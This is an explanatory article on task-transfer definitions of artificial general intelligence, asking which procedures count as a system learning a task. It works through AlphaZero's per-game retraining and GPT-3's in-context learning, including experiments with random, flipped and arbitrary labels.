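# Task-transfer definitions of AGI: what counts as learning a task

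## What the definition says and what it leaves open

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would match people across most or all intellectual tasks. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which does one sort of thing, such as playing chess or recognising faces. They have never agreed on a definition of AGI, and existing definitions differ over what a machine would have to show. A task-breadth definition requires a system that can already perform any intellectual task a human can perform, while a task-transfer definition requires one that can learn any task a human can learn, given a reasonable amount of experience.

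A task-breadth definition of AGI requires a machine that can already do the work of every human occupation, whereas a task-transfer definition requires one that can learn work it has not done before. Suppose a firm needs someone to sort its invoices. The first machine is like an applicant who has done that work for ten years and can start on Monday. The second is like an applicant who has never handled an invoice but, after two weeks beside a colleague, sorts them just as well. A machine could satisfy either definition without the other. One with a vast stock of fixed skills would have breadth until a new kind of work appeared, and one that knew very little at first might still be able to learn anything.

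Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort existing definitions along this line, separating AI that can learn to do tasks from AI that can do them "out of the box". They would rather drop the term AGI, because they think human intelligence is itself specialised, but of the two approaches they prefer learning. They argue that defining AGI by performance requires testing a machine on an endless list of tasks, whereas learning can be measured by how quickly a system adapts to a new one. That advantage holds only if people agree on when adaptation begins. The trainee's fortnight is easy to time, but a machine's adaptation could be timed from when a clerk types an instruction, or from months earlier, when engineers began training it on text about bookkeeping.

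### From Turing's child machine to ARC Prize

The idea is older than the term. Alan Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in a typed conversation, and suggested that programmers might write the mind of a child and educate it, instead of writing an adult mind. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets", and so would be easy to program. He expected teaching the machine to take about as much work as teaching a human child. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another design.

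Turing also proposed teaching the machine through rewards and punishments, which could make it more or less likely to repeat what it had just done. But if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information conveyed could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments applied. He therefore added a way to give the machine statements in a symbolic language. An order such as "Do your homework now" could enter its store of established facts and lead it to act without any reward. Both methods have modern counterparts in repeated correction, which alters a system's tendencies, and plain instructions, which the system follows. Turing also addressed how a machine can learn when fixed rules describe everything it will ever do. He replied that those rules stay the same, while learning changes less ambitious rules that hold only temporarily. He did not settle how much credit for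 the result belongs to the experimenter, who deserves some if she discards nine child machines and the tenth learns well.

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in his essay "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005) that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. Rather than building a special-purpose system for each task, he favoured "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn, and be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that humans can perform. The essay therefore supports both readings, since the goal is to do the work and the method is teaching. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the "employment test" that Nilsson offered as a replacement for Turing's conversation game. To pass, programs need at least the potential to automate economically important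 jobs completely. This is a loose criterion, since a program that would need two more years of engineering before it could do any bookkeeping might have that potential. MIRI also quotes a proposal that it ranks as less demanding but that does specify the conditions of teaching: a robot would have to enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as the other students, and get its degree.

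The term AGI came later than the idea. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 and suggested it for a book. That book, *Artificial General Intelligence* (edited by Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007), made learning part of the description. It describes AGI systems as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving complex problems in a variety of contexts, and learning to solve new problems that they did not know about when they were created. In 2007 most readers would have understood that last condition, because a program's creation ended when its programmers stopped writing. The condition is harder to apply to a model that has processed a large part of the public internet before its release, because few people could say with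 confidence which problems were missing from that material.

Peter Voss, in a chapter of the same book, went further than its editors. He defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything in principle, and identified it by a system's ability to acquire and improve skills, however few it starts with. He wanted the learning to be autonomous and cumulative, and to happen "without program changes". In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) survey definitions of AGI and quote a simpler one from Murray Shanahan's 2015 book *The Technological Singularity*: an AI that is not specialised for particular jobs and "can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human". They also include Legg's definition, a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The two differ only in that Shanahan's requires the system to be able to learn the tasks and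 Legg's requires it to be able to do them, yet Morris and colleagues put both at the same level of their own scale.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". The efficiency requirement follows the formal measure of intelligence that François Chollet proposed in 2019. Turing had only assumed that a machine's education would take about as much work as a child's. ARC Prize makes human efficiency a condition, so a system that needs a thousand times the practice to reach the same skill does not qualify.

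### Kriuk's four families

The labels "task-breadth" and "task-transfer" come from Boris Kriuk's *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026). The book is an independent, self-published monograph that reports no new experiments. Kriuk also uses it to argue his own thesis, that the next stage after narrow AI is a system that needs no human to choose its settings. His classification of definitions is not an agreed scheme, but its content deserves attention. It divides the definitions into four families.

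- Task-breadth definitions refer to something observable, since anyone can list tasks and score a machine on each. But the list has no end, and a very large collection of narrow skills could come close to satisfying the definition while missing its point.
- Task-transfer definitions ask whether a system can learn to do a task. Their weakness is that "learning" is ambiguous.
- Capability-ensemble definitions list abilities that a system must have, such as reasoning, memory, planning and social understanding. They are useful for diagnosis, but no list is ever complete, and a bundle of separate abilities may not amount to general intelligence.
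- Unifying-mechanism definitions identify AGI with a single underlying process from which the abilities would follow, for example a universal method of inference. Kriuk finds the proposed mechanisms uncomputable, unverifiable or too abstract to test.

Kriuk complains that task-transfer definitions don't say which procedures count as learning a task. Prompting, fine-tuning and full retraining are all candidates. Kriuk also complains that a system might "merely simulate learning through sufficiently broad pretraining", which means it appears to learn a task but relies on earlier training that already covered that task or closely related ones.

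The complaint about procedures is hard to answer from the definitions themselves. The complaint about simulation needs more care than Kriuk gives it, because the human trainee also starts with prior knowledge. She can already read, add and tell a supplier's name from an address, yet we would still say she learned to sort invoices. Prior knowledge alone therefore cannot rule out learning. How close that knowledge is to the task would matter, but outsiders cannot check this for most commercial models because they cannot inspect the training data.

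### One task, taught in three ways

A modern language model is a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. For each input, the training program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest training run. It uses broad data such as books, web pages and computer code, and a language model is trained mostly to predict the next fragment of text. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, but the context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text and other input that the model can read while it produces an answer.

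Suppose the firm gives its invoices to such a model. Each invoice must go under one of twelve codes, and no outsider would guess some of the firm's rules. For example, repairs to the delivery van count as transport, but new tyres count as stock.

The quickest way to teach a model to sort invoices is with a prompt. A clerk types the rules into the context, adds thirty invoices with their correct codes, and puts the new invoice at the end. If the model sorts better than it did without that material, it has shown in-context learning, which means improvement from instructions or examples in the context with the weights unchanged. This requires no engineer or training run, but the clerk or some software has to supply the rules and examples again in each new conversation.

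Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. For example, an engineer collects five thousand old invoices with their codes and trains a pretrained model on them. The new version can apply the house rules from then on without examples in its prompt. But because the same weights serve every other task, fine-tuning on new work frequently makes a model worse at old work, as Kriuk notes in arguing that today's large models still depend on human upkeep.

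In retraining, the engineer discards the old weights and trains a new model for the job from scratch. This loses everything the old model learned, including the ability to read. If she trains only on invoices, she gets a specialist that cannot write a letter to a supplier, and it will probably need far more than five thousand examples. If she repeats pretraining with the invoices mixed in, she pays for all of pretraining again. Only the training program carries over, and it corresponds to the part of Turing's machine that stayed the same while the machine learned.

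All three routes end with the invoices in the right piles. That would be enough under a task-breadth definition, but a task-transfer definition also requires someone to decide which of the routes counts as the system learning the job. The learning can also be simulated. Bookkeeping manuals and sample invoices are common on the web, so a model may sort ordinary invoices correctly after two or three examples because its pretraining already covered that work. The rule about tyres is a better test because it exists only inside the firm.

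### What existing wordings exclude

Some definitions do limit what counts as learning a task. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' professional association, describes the capacity to acquire new skills efficiently and carry knowledge from one setting into another "without task-specific retraining". That clause rules out having an engineer start afresh for the invoices. It very likely rules out fine-tuning too, because fine-tuning on invoices is training for a specific task, although IEEE does not distinguish between fine-tuning and starting afresh.

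Another common wording excludes "task-specific reprogramming", which is close to Voss's condition that a system gains capabilities without program changes. This wording excludes less than a ban on retraining does. If an engineer retrains a network on invoices and changes only the weights, not the code, her system fails the test about retraining but passes the one about reprogramming. Shanahan's formula and ARC Prize's contain neither condition.

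Morris and colleagues recommend that definitions of AGI concern capabilities and not processes, so that nobody excludes a machine merely because it works differently from a brain. This is a reason to leave the learning procedure out of the definition. But they also require the ability to learn new skills, and learning happens over time. If a system sorts invoices correctly, the sorted invoices don't show whether it learned the skill that morning or has had it since pretraining. To tell, observers need to know something about how the system produced the result, or at least how it performed before anyone taught it.

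### Six blanks in "system S can learn task T"

Definitions of AGI can leave more open than the choice of procedure. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint on how institutions might judge claims about AGI, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that these definitions usually have hidden parameters, which largely determine the verdict. "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or what access and effort they get. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under a definition based on performance and failed under one based on acquiring skills. He chose the definitions and did all the scoring himself, so this is an illustration rather than a measurement, but "system S can learn task T" clearly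 has hidden parameters that can affect the verdict in the same way.

That sentence leaves at least six things unspecified. No single source gives this list, which is provisional and meant for comparing the cases that follow.

1. What S includes. S may be the model alone or the model with its harness, the software around it that feeds it input, runs its actions and decides what it may remember. Burnell and colleagues favour judging the whole system, since developers often do not disclose the parts and people use them together. They concede the awkward result that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent on picking up a calculator. In the firm's case, a harness that pastes the house rules into every new conversation would make the prompted model look as though it remembered them.

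2. How much experience S gets. "A reasonable amount" could mean thirty invoices or five thousand. ARC Prize's answer is the amount a human would need, which is firmer but raises the matter of what to count. If the count starts with the first invoice, pretraining is free. If it includes pretraining, then the trainee's childhood and schooling should presumably go on her side of the ledger.

3. Who supplies help. Kriuk proposes that testers report an "adaptation budget" in two currencies, examples of the new task and decisions by humans, and he would rank a system that needs many examples and no decisions above one that needs few examples and many decisions. This catches something that a plain score leaves out, for instance the afternoon the clerk spent rewording her prompt. His wider test, which turns on who does the adapting, is severe if applied to people: the trainee too had a colleague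 who picked the examples and explained the codes. A definition that takes human learners as its standard has to allow the help that human learners ordinarily receive.

4. What may change. The candidates include the context, a file of notes, the weights and the program itself. A ban on changing the weights would be strict in an odd way, because people learn through lasting changes in their brains, and fine-tuning resembles that more closely than a prompt does. The objection behind phrases like "task-specific retraining" may really be to an outsider doing the changing, in which case it belongs under the third blank.

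5. How good the result must be. Morris and colleagues offer a scale on which a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. For these levels they compare a system only with people who have the skill in question. Burnell and colleagues would compare it with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A model that sorts invoices as well as a mediocre clerk falls short of "competent" against other clerks and might look excellent against the general public.

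6. How long it must last. The prompted model keeps the tyre rule for one conversation, and the fine-tuned model keeps it until someone changes the weights. Burnell and colleagues treat learning and memory as separate faculties, so on their scheme a system could score well at picking up a rule and badly at having it next week. Most employers would not say that a clerk in that condition had learned the job. Voss's demand that learning be cumulative is stricter still, since each new skill must then leave the earlier ones in working order.

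## AlphaZero: one algorithm, retrained for each game

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that the AI laboratory DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without studying any human games. It is a clear case of full retraining, because the engineers trained a new network for each of the three games. Stockfish, a computer chess champion of 2016, judged positions by handwritten features, took its first moves from an opening book and looked up positions with few pieces in a precalculated table. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero used none of these methods, unlike strong chess programs of the time.

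### How self-play training works

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its weights are random at first, so both outputs are useless until the network has gone through repeated cycles of training.

1. From the current position, the program simulates 800 lines of play. In each, it favours moves that it has tried little so far, that the network considers probable and that have led to good estimates.
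2. It counts how often the search chose each first move, turns the counts into a new set of probabilities, π, and draws its actual move from them. It then does the same for the other side.
3. When the game ends, the rules give the true result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. The training program adjusts the weights to bring v closer to z and p closer to π.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

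The fourth step reduces a single measure of error:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here θ is the network's weights. The term (z − v)² grows with the error in the predicted result, and −π·log p grows as the network's move probabilities depart from those of the search. The last term discourages large weights, and c sets how strongly. The cycle works because looking ahead usually produces better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to predict the search's results then gives the next search a better starting point.

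### What the three games shared

Silver and colleagues used the same network design and settings for all three games, except that they scaled the random noise that makes the program try unusual moves to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game for 700,000 steps, starting from random weights rather than weights learned on another game.

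| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Time to overtake an earlier program | Result of a 100-game match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | under 2 hours (Elmo) | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

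Elmo was the reigning computer champion at shogi, and the two Go programs were DeepMind's own. The version of AlphaGo Zero in the match had trained for only three days, but DeepMind eventually trained the program for far longer.

The training times are short because DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. A single one of the 5,000 chips would have needed about five years to play the chess games and nineteen to play the Go games. AlphaZero also practised far more than a human could. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaZero played roughly 240 times as many. If "a reasonable amount of experience" means what a person would need, as it does for ARC Prize, AlphaZero does not meet that standard in chess, its best-known success.

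People also supplied the rules of each game, as a program that the search could use to find out where a move led, whether the game was over and who had won. They designed the board encoding as well. The chess network receives 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, which record where each kind of piece stood over the last eight positions, along with details such as castling rights. The Go network receives 17 grids of 19 by 19, so a chess network could not take in a Go position. This encoding may have mattered less than it seems, since Silver and colleagues also tried a plainer way of listing the moves in chess and shogi and got almost identical results after slightly slower training.

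AlphaZero's generality came partly from engineers who already had chess and shogi in mind. AlphaGo Zero, which played only Go, was built on the assumptions that rotating or mirroring the board does not change a position's meaning and that every game ends in a win or a loss. Neither holds in chess, where pawns move only forward and many games are drawn, so the engineers removed the first assumption and replaced the second. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a general approach could also be strong. That is fair for chess, shogi and Go, but all three have two players, a board that both can see, exact rules and a clear result.

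AlphaZero did learn chess, whatever other problems retraining has as a standard. Its weights began as random numbers, so earlier training could not have covered the game, as it might have with a language model. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered all twelve of the most common human openings during self-play. Its skill also came largely from what the network had learned, since it examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish.

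### Which part of AlphaZero can learn a new game?

Suppose that someone invents a board game tomorrow. Whether AlphaZero "can learn" it depends on what the name refers to.

AlphaZero's trained chess network cannot learn another game, because its weights are fixed and it accepts only chess positions as input. It plays chess better than any human but can do nothing else, so it is a narrow system by almost any definition.

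The algorithm can probably learn a new game if somebody writes the rules as a program and describes the board, as it did with all three games in the paper. But it would fail at sorting the firm's invoices from the previous section, because that task has no rules that determine a winner. Self-play could not reveal that this firm counts new tyres as stock. The algorithm can therefore learn a family of games, which is a much narrower range than all the tasks a human can learn. Even within that family, the shogi network gained nothing from the chess network's 44 million games, and no single network played both, so AlphaZero does not meet Peter Voss's condition that learning be cumulative.

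The algorithm and its engineers together can learn far more than the algorithm alone. The engineers could drop self-play, collect several thousand labelled invoices and train a network on those, and they could do something similar for X-rays or speech. But people already satisfy the definition without the algorithm, so a definition that allows engineers to redesign the training for every task measures the engineers' abilities.

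### If loading a program counts as learning

Without any limit on retraining, much simpler machines than AlphaZero would qualify as AGI. An ordinary laptop is a universal computer apart from its finite memory, so with the right program and enough memory and time, it could carry out any computation that another computer can. Suppose that for every task humans can learn, some program could perform it, as most people who expect AGI on digital computers already believe. Loading that program would give the laptop the skill. Retraining replaces the numbers that determine what a network does, while loading a program replaces the instructions that determine what a laptop does. If replacing the numbers always counts as learning, regardless of what the engineers put in, it is hard to see why replacing the instructions does not. Every laptop could then learn any task a human can, and the definition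 would exclude almost nothing.

In *Cognitive Development and Potential* (2017), a chapter of his book *The Measure of All Minds*, José Hernández-Orallo asks whether a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, could acquire any ability if it were properly "educated" and speed did not matter. He then asks the same about humans, who are in a way universal machines too. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk hold that the brain can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, as Goldfeder and colleagues report. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In chess, for example, even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best human player ever, plays far worse than the best computers. But even if Hassabis and Musk are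 right, what a machine could learn with unlimited resources is a poor test of AGI, because a laptop would pass it too.

In *On potential cognitive abilities in the machine kingdom* (2013), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe try to make the idea of potential more precise. They observe that people usually judge animals, including humans, by what they could become rather than by what they are. A newborn child cannot speak, but we do not put her in the same class as a stone. Two restrictions keep this idea from applying to everything. A potential ability concerns how quickly a subject would attain the ability and how likely it is to do so, and it depends on which environments the subject might meet and how probable each one is. They define permanent and temporal potentials separately; their earlier report, *Potential Properties of Turing Machines* (2012), calls the temporal kind "transitory". A network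 whose engineers plan to freeze its weights after training might be an example of temporal potential, because its ability to improve ends on a known date.

These restrictions exclude the laptop in most settings. Among ordinary users and files, it has almost no chance of receiving a complete program for diagnosing illness, and it will not write one itself. But if a programmer there has the finished program and wants to install it, the laptop is likely to acquire the skill quickly. Requirements for speed and likelihood therefore help only when a definition also specifies what the surroundings may contain. AlphaZero's potential also depends on its surroundings. In a data centre, with the rules supplied, it reaches championship strength at chess within hours. On a single chip it would take years, and it could not begin without someone to encode the rules.

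Training AlphaZero still differs from installing Stockfish. Someone who installs Stockfish supplies the finished skill, whereas AlphaZero's engineers supplied the rules of chess, and nobody can tell directly from the rules how to play well. The gap between what people supplied and what the network could eventually do is a reasonable measure of how much it learned, and for an installed program that gap is zero.

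### The comparison with schooling

Someone who counts retraining as learning can point out that people also need years of school. The engineers who prepare a machine's training and pay for its chips arguably play the same role as the teachers and taxpayers who support a bookkeeper's education. In one respect AlphaZero had less help than a child at a chess club, because the child gets advice and corrections as well as the rules.

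The comparison with schooling supports counting long and expensive training as part of learning, provided that the same learner comes out of it and can use it again. It does not justify starting afresh for every task. A bookkeeper goes through school once and uses what she learned there in every later job, so learning to sort the firm's invoices takes her only another two weeks. AlphaZero started from scratch for each game. If parents raised three siblings from birth to play a different game each, we might say that children in this family can learn games, but we would not say that the chess player can learn Go because her brother did.

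### Who does the adapting

Kriuk defines a system as narrow in a given setting if, when the setting changes, a human acting from outside makes every change in the system's behaviour that the new setting requires. The number of tasks the system can do doesn't matter, so a language model that writes poetry and debugs code is still narrow if people have to prompt, fine-tune or retrain it whenever their needs change.

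AlphaZero is hard to place on this test. It would never have moved from chess to shogi unless engineers had encoded the new game and started a new run, which makes it look narrow. Yet once the run began, the program generated its own 24 million games, and no human chose a move or set a weight. Kriuk also proposes a numerical index of adaptivity:

α = (1 − h/h_max) × ρ

In this formula, h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist system, and ρ is performance relative to that specialist, from 0 to 1. AlphaZero would score close to 1 on the three board games, since it beat the specialists with hardly any tuning for each game. The index applies only to a stated range of tasks, and AlphaZero's score would fall sharply if that range included tasks involving invoices.

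By the same definition, the trainee who learns from a colleague can look narrow too. Suppose the firm changes its codes every spring and the colleague explains them each time. If her job requires no other changes, a human acting from outside seems to produce all of them, and she is narrow at sorting invoices. Kriuk says that when a clerk types the same explanation into a language model, "the human is the adaptation mechanism". But if the trainee is responsible for her own adaptation because the colleague only provides information, the model should be responsible for its own too, since the clerk also only provides information.

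Kriuk could reply that people also adapt without being told. A trainee might notice that one supplier has begun to put repairs and tyres on a single bill, and work out for herself how to divide it. Because his definition concerns every required change, this one would be enough to keep her from counting as narrow. But the test would then measure initiative rather than learning, since a pupil who discovers nothing alone but remembers everything her teachers explain has still learned it. Kriuk's suggestion that narrowness comes in degrees is more useful, because observers can count how often the trainee and the machine each needed human intervention.

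Some later systems play many games with a single set of weights. Unlike AlphaZero's separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, one network has all the skills and can use what it learned from one game in another. But if engineers included all those games in the same training run, the network may play them all and still be unable to learn anything new. To find out, they would have to train it on a game they had left out, starting from its existing weights.

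## GPT-3: new tasks from examples in a prompt

OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020. DeepMind had trained a new AlphaZero network for every game, but OpenAI tried GPT-3 on more than two dozen sets of test questions and changed only the instructions and examples in the context. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Researchers have disagreed since then about whether it is learning, because the examples may only show the model which of its existing skills to use.

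Before GPT-3, getting a language model to do a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Most people, by contrast, can sort happy sentences from sad ones after a one-line request. Brown and colleagues hoped that a much larger model would come closer to this ability. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its general type.

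### Three kinds of prompt and two loops

Brown and colleagues compared three kinds of prompt.

- A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no examples.
- A one-shot prompt has an instruction and one worked example.
- A few-shot prompt has as many worked examples as fit in the context, which for GPT-3 was usually between 10 and 100.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with a zero-shot prompt, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they probably helped by showing what sort of answer was wanted rather than by supplying missing facts. Brown and colleagues thought one-shot prompts, and sometimes zero-shot ones, gave the fairest comparison with people, who often get a task explained with a single example.

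"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes the whole process as two loops. The outer loop is pretraining, which gives the model a broad set of skills. The inner loop takes place within a single stretch of text. Pretraining can produce an inner loop because ordinary text often repeats a small task. For instance, a web page might list twenty English words with their French translations, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better.

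Brown and colleagues write that, in the inner loop, the model uses its skills to "rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task". The distinction matters for a task-transfer definition because a model that adapts acquires something from the prompt, rather than recognising a task it had already learned to do in pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that covered both possibilities.

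### Scrambled words and invented words

Brown and colleagues tested whether GPT-3 could do more than recognise familiar tasks by making up tasks unlikely to occur in its training data. In five of them, the model had to restore a distorted word, and the few-shot prompts contained 100 examples.

| Distortion | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted between letters | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
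| Middle scrambled, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Letters rotated | lyinevitab | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Middle scrambled, one letter fixed at each end | criroptuon | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Letters reversed | stcejbo | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 could hardly do any of these tasks from an instruction alone, but four of the five improved greatly with examples. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that it was learning the tasks from the prompt, although they could not be certain that the training data contained nothing similar. They had tried to remove test material from that data, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. The overlaps they found for reversed words and anagrams were mostly palindromes, such as "kayak = kayak", and other trivial cases.

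The results on scrambled words are good evidence, but not proof, of learning. GPT-3 could already spell "succession", and its training data surely included text with stray punctuation. The examples may have done little more than indicate that the word should be cleaned up. The results on reversed words are evidence against learning. Reversing a word is a very simple rule for a person, yet a hundred examples did not teach it to GPT-3. The input format may be part of the reason, since GPT-3 received text in fragments that averaged about 0.7 of a word, without direct access to single letters.

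Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each in a sentence. Told that a "Gigamuru" is a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about owning one that was a gift from an uncle. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote a slightly awkward sentence with the past tense "screeghed". All five of its sentences were at least plausible, and the researchers discarded none. The demonstration was not scored, and it mixes the two processes. The meaning of "Gigamuru" was new to the model, but dictionaries are full of definitions followed by sentences that use the word.

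GPT-3 got 80.2% of 2,000 three-digit additions right with a few-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for these problems and found only 17, so GPT-3 cannot have memorised most of the answers. But it could have learned how to add during pretraining, in which case the prompt taught it nothing about addition.

Brown and colleagues said they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks "from scratch" or identified tasks it had met in training. The possibilities they described ranged from training data with examples just like those in the test, to data with the same task in another format, to data with a general task of which the test is one variety, to the model learning an entirely new skill. They expected GPT-3's place in this range to vary by task, with translation near the first end and tasks involving invented words near the last. They added that it is also unclear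 which skills people learn from scratch.

### Random labels

A pair of terms for the two ends of this range comes from Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. Task recognition means using examples to identify which already known task is wanted. Task learning means using them to acquire a mapping from inputs to answers that the model did not have. If a model relies on recognition alone, then

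p(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, {x₁, …, x_K}, {y₁, …, y_K})

The left side of the equation is the probability that the model gives answer y to a new input x after reading K examples, each an input paired with its label. The right side is the probability of the same answer when the model has the same inputs and labels but doesn't know which label belongs to which input. The equation means that the pairing makes no difference. For example, a model could see unpaired film reviews and labels reading "positive" and "negative", work out that someone wants the reviews sorted by opinion, and do so with what it already knows.

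Before the terms existed, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had already broken this pairing in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* by replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones. They tested six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3, using two methods of extracting an answer from each and up to 26 sets of questions. Each prompt normally held 16 examples. Random labels would ruin the result in ordinary training, but here they lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on text classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

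Performance fell further, by 3 to 16 points in most of their setups, when Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences. The examples therefore helped mainly by showing the kind of text to expect, the possible labels and the layout. Min and colleagues then asked whether this counts as learning. Their models did not learn the task if that means picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels from the examples, but they did if it includes adjusting to the expected texts, labels and format and doing better as a result. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper on how neural networks are designed, still uses the broad sense, applying the term in-context learning to any model that adapts to and learns from its context.

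Not every result matched the averages. On a set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. The choice of tasks also favoured recognition, since they came from well-known tests of skills such as judging opinions or detecting hate speech, and the internet contains many examples of both. And a person who saw a glowing review marked "negative" might well assume a misprint and keep sorting correctly, so ignoring bad examples does not show that a person or model is unable to learn from good ones.

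### A flipped label, worked through

Flipped labels are a harder test because the examples follow a consistent rule that contradicts what the model already knows. Suppose a prompt contains 32 film reviews, half of them favourable. Every favourable review is labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". The prompt ends with a new review, "A warm, funny film", and leaves its label blank.

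A model that only recognises tasks uses the film reviews and the two familiar labels to identify the task as judging opinions, and answers "positive". Under the equation above, it must give this answer, because flipping every label in a balanced set still leaves 16 of each kind, so the collections of reviews and labels are unchanged. A model that learns the mapping learns from the examples that praise is labelled "negative", and answers "negative". The table compares this with the other ways of labelling the examples.

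| Labels in the examples | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | positive |
| Random | positive | a guess, as there is no rule to learn |
| Flipped | positive | negative |
| Arbitrary (praise is "foo", criticism is "bar") | a guess between "foo" and "bar" | foo |

With correct labels, the two processes give the same answer, which is why ordinary test scores cannot separate them.

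Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this experiment on several families of models. They used 16 examples for each label and 100 test questions for each task, and marked the answers against the ordinary, unflipped labels. A model that followed the flipped rule would therefore score below 50%. One of GPT-3's successors, text-davinci-002, averaged 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with flipped ones. Relying only on recognition would have kept its score at 90.3%, while always following the flipped examples would have lowered it to 9.7%. If each answer came from either the old rule or the new one, and the model was equally accurate with both, about 84% of its answers came from the new one. By this rough calculation, recognition played a minor part in this model's answers.

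GPT-3's score, by contrast, fell only to about the level of guessing, even when every label was flipped. The examples interfered with the rule GPT-3 already followed but did not get it to adopt the new one. Many smaller models hardly changed their answers. Min and colleagues' result therefore holds for the models they tested, the largest of which was GPT-3, but not for every language model.

Even large models seem to do worse when a task's rule is flipped. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports results for LLaMA and Falcon models, averaged over 100 runs, with as many examples as each test allowed. The models usually performed significantly worse on the flipped version of a task than on the normal version.

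### Arbitrary labels

Flipped labels test whether a model can set aside what it knows, which learning a new task doesn't normally require. Arbitrary labels avoid this conflict with prior knowledge. Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with digits and deleted everything in the prompt that described the task. They reassigned the digits at random for each prompt because they had found that models tended to associate even "0" with "negative". They compared the results with those for correct and random labels on 16 sets of texts, using models from three families with between 350 million and 175 billion weights.

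The score with random labels, which reflects recognition, hardly depended on the size of the model or the number of examples. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model did about 10 points better than chance, and the largest did not do much better. The score with arbitrary labels, which reflects learning, was poor in small models however many examples they had. In large models it rose steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with arbitrary digits as with the correct words.

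Pan and colleagues saw a problem with calling this learning. A model that sorts reviews into "0" and "1" may be relying on the distinction between praise and criticism that it acquired in pretraining. If so, it has learned only what to call the two groups. They conceded that this could be an advanced form of recognition. Their results partly fit this explanation, because the improvement was weaker on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

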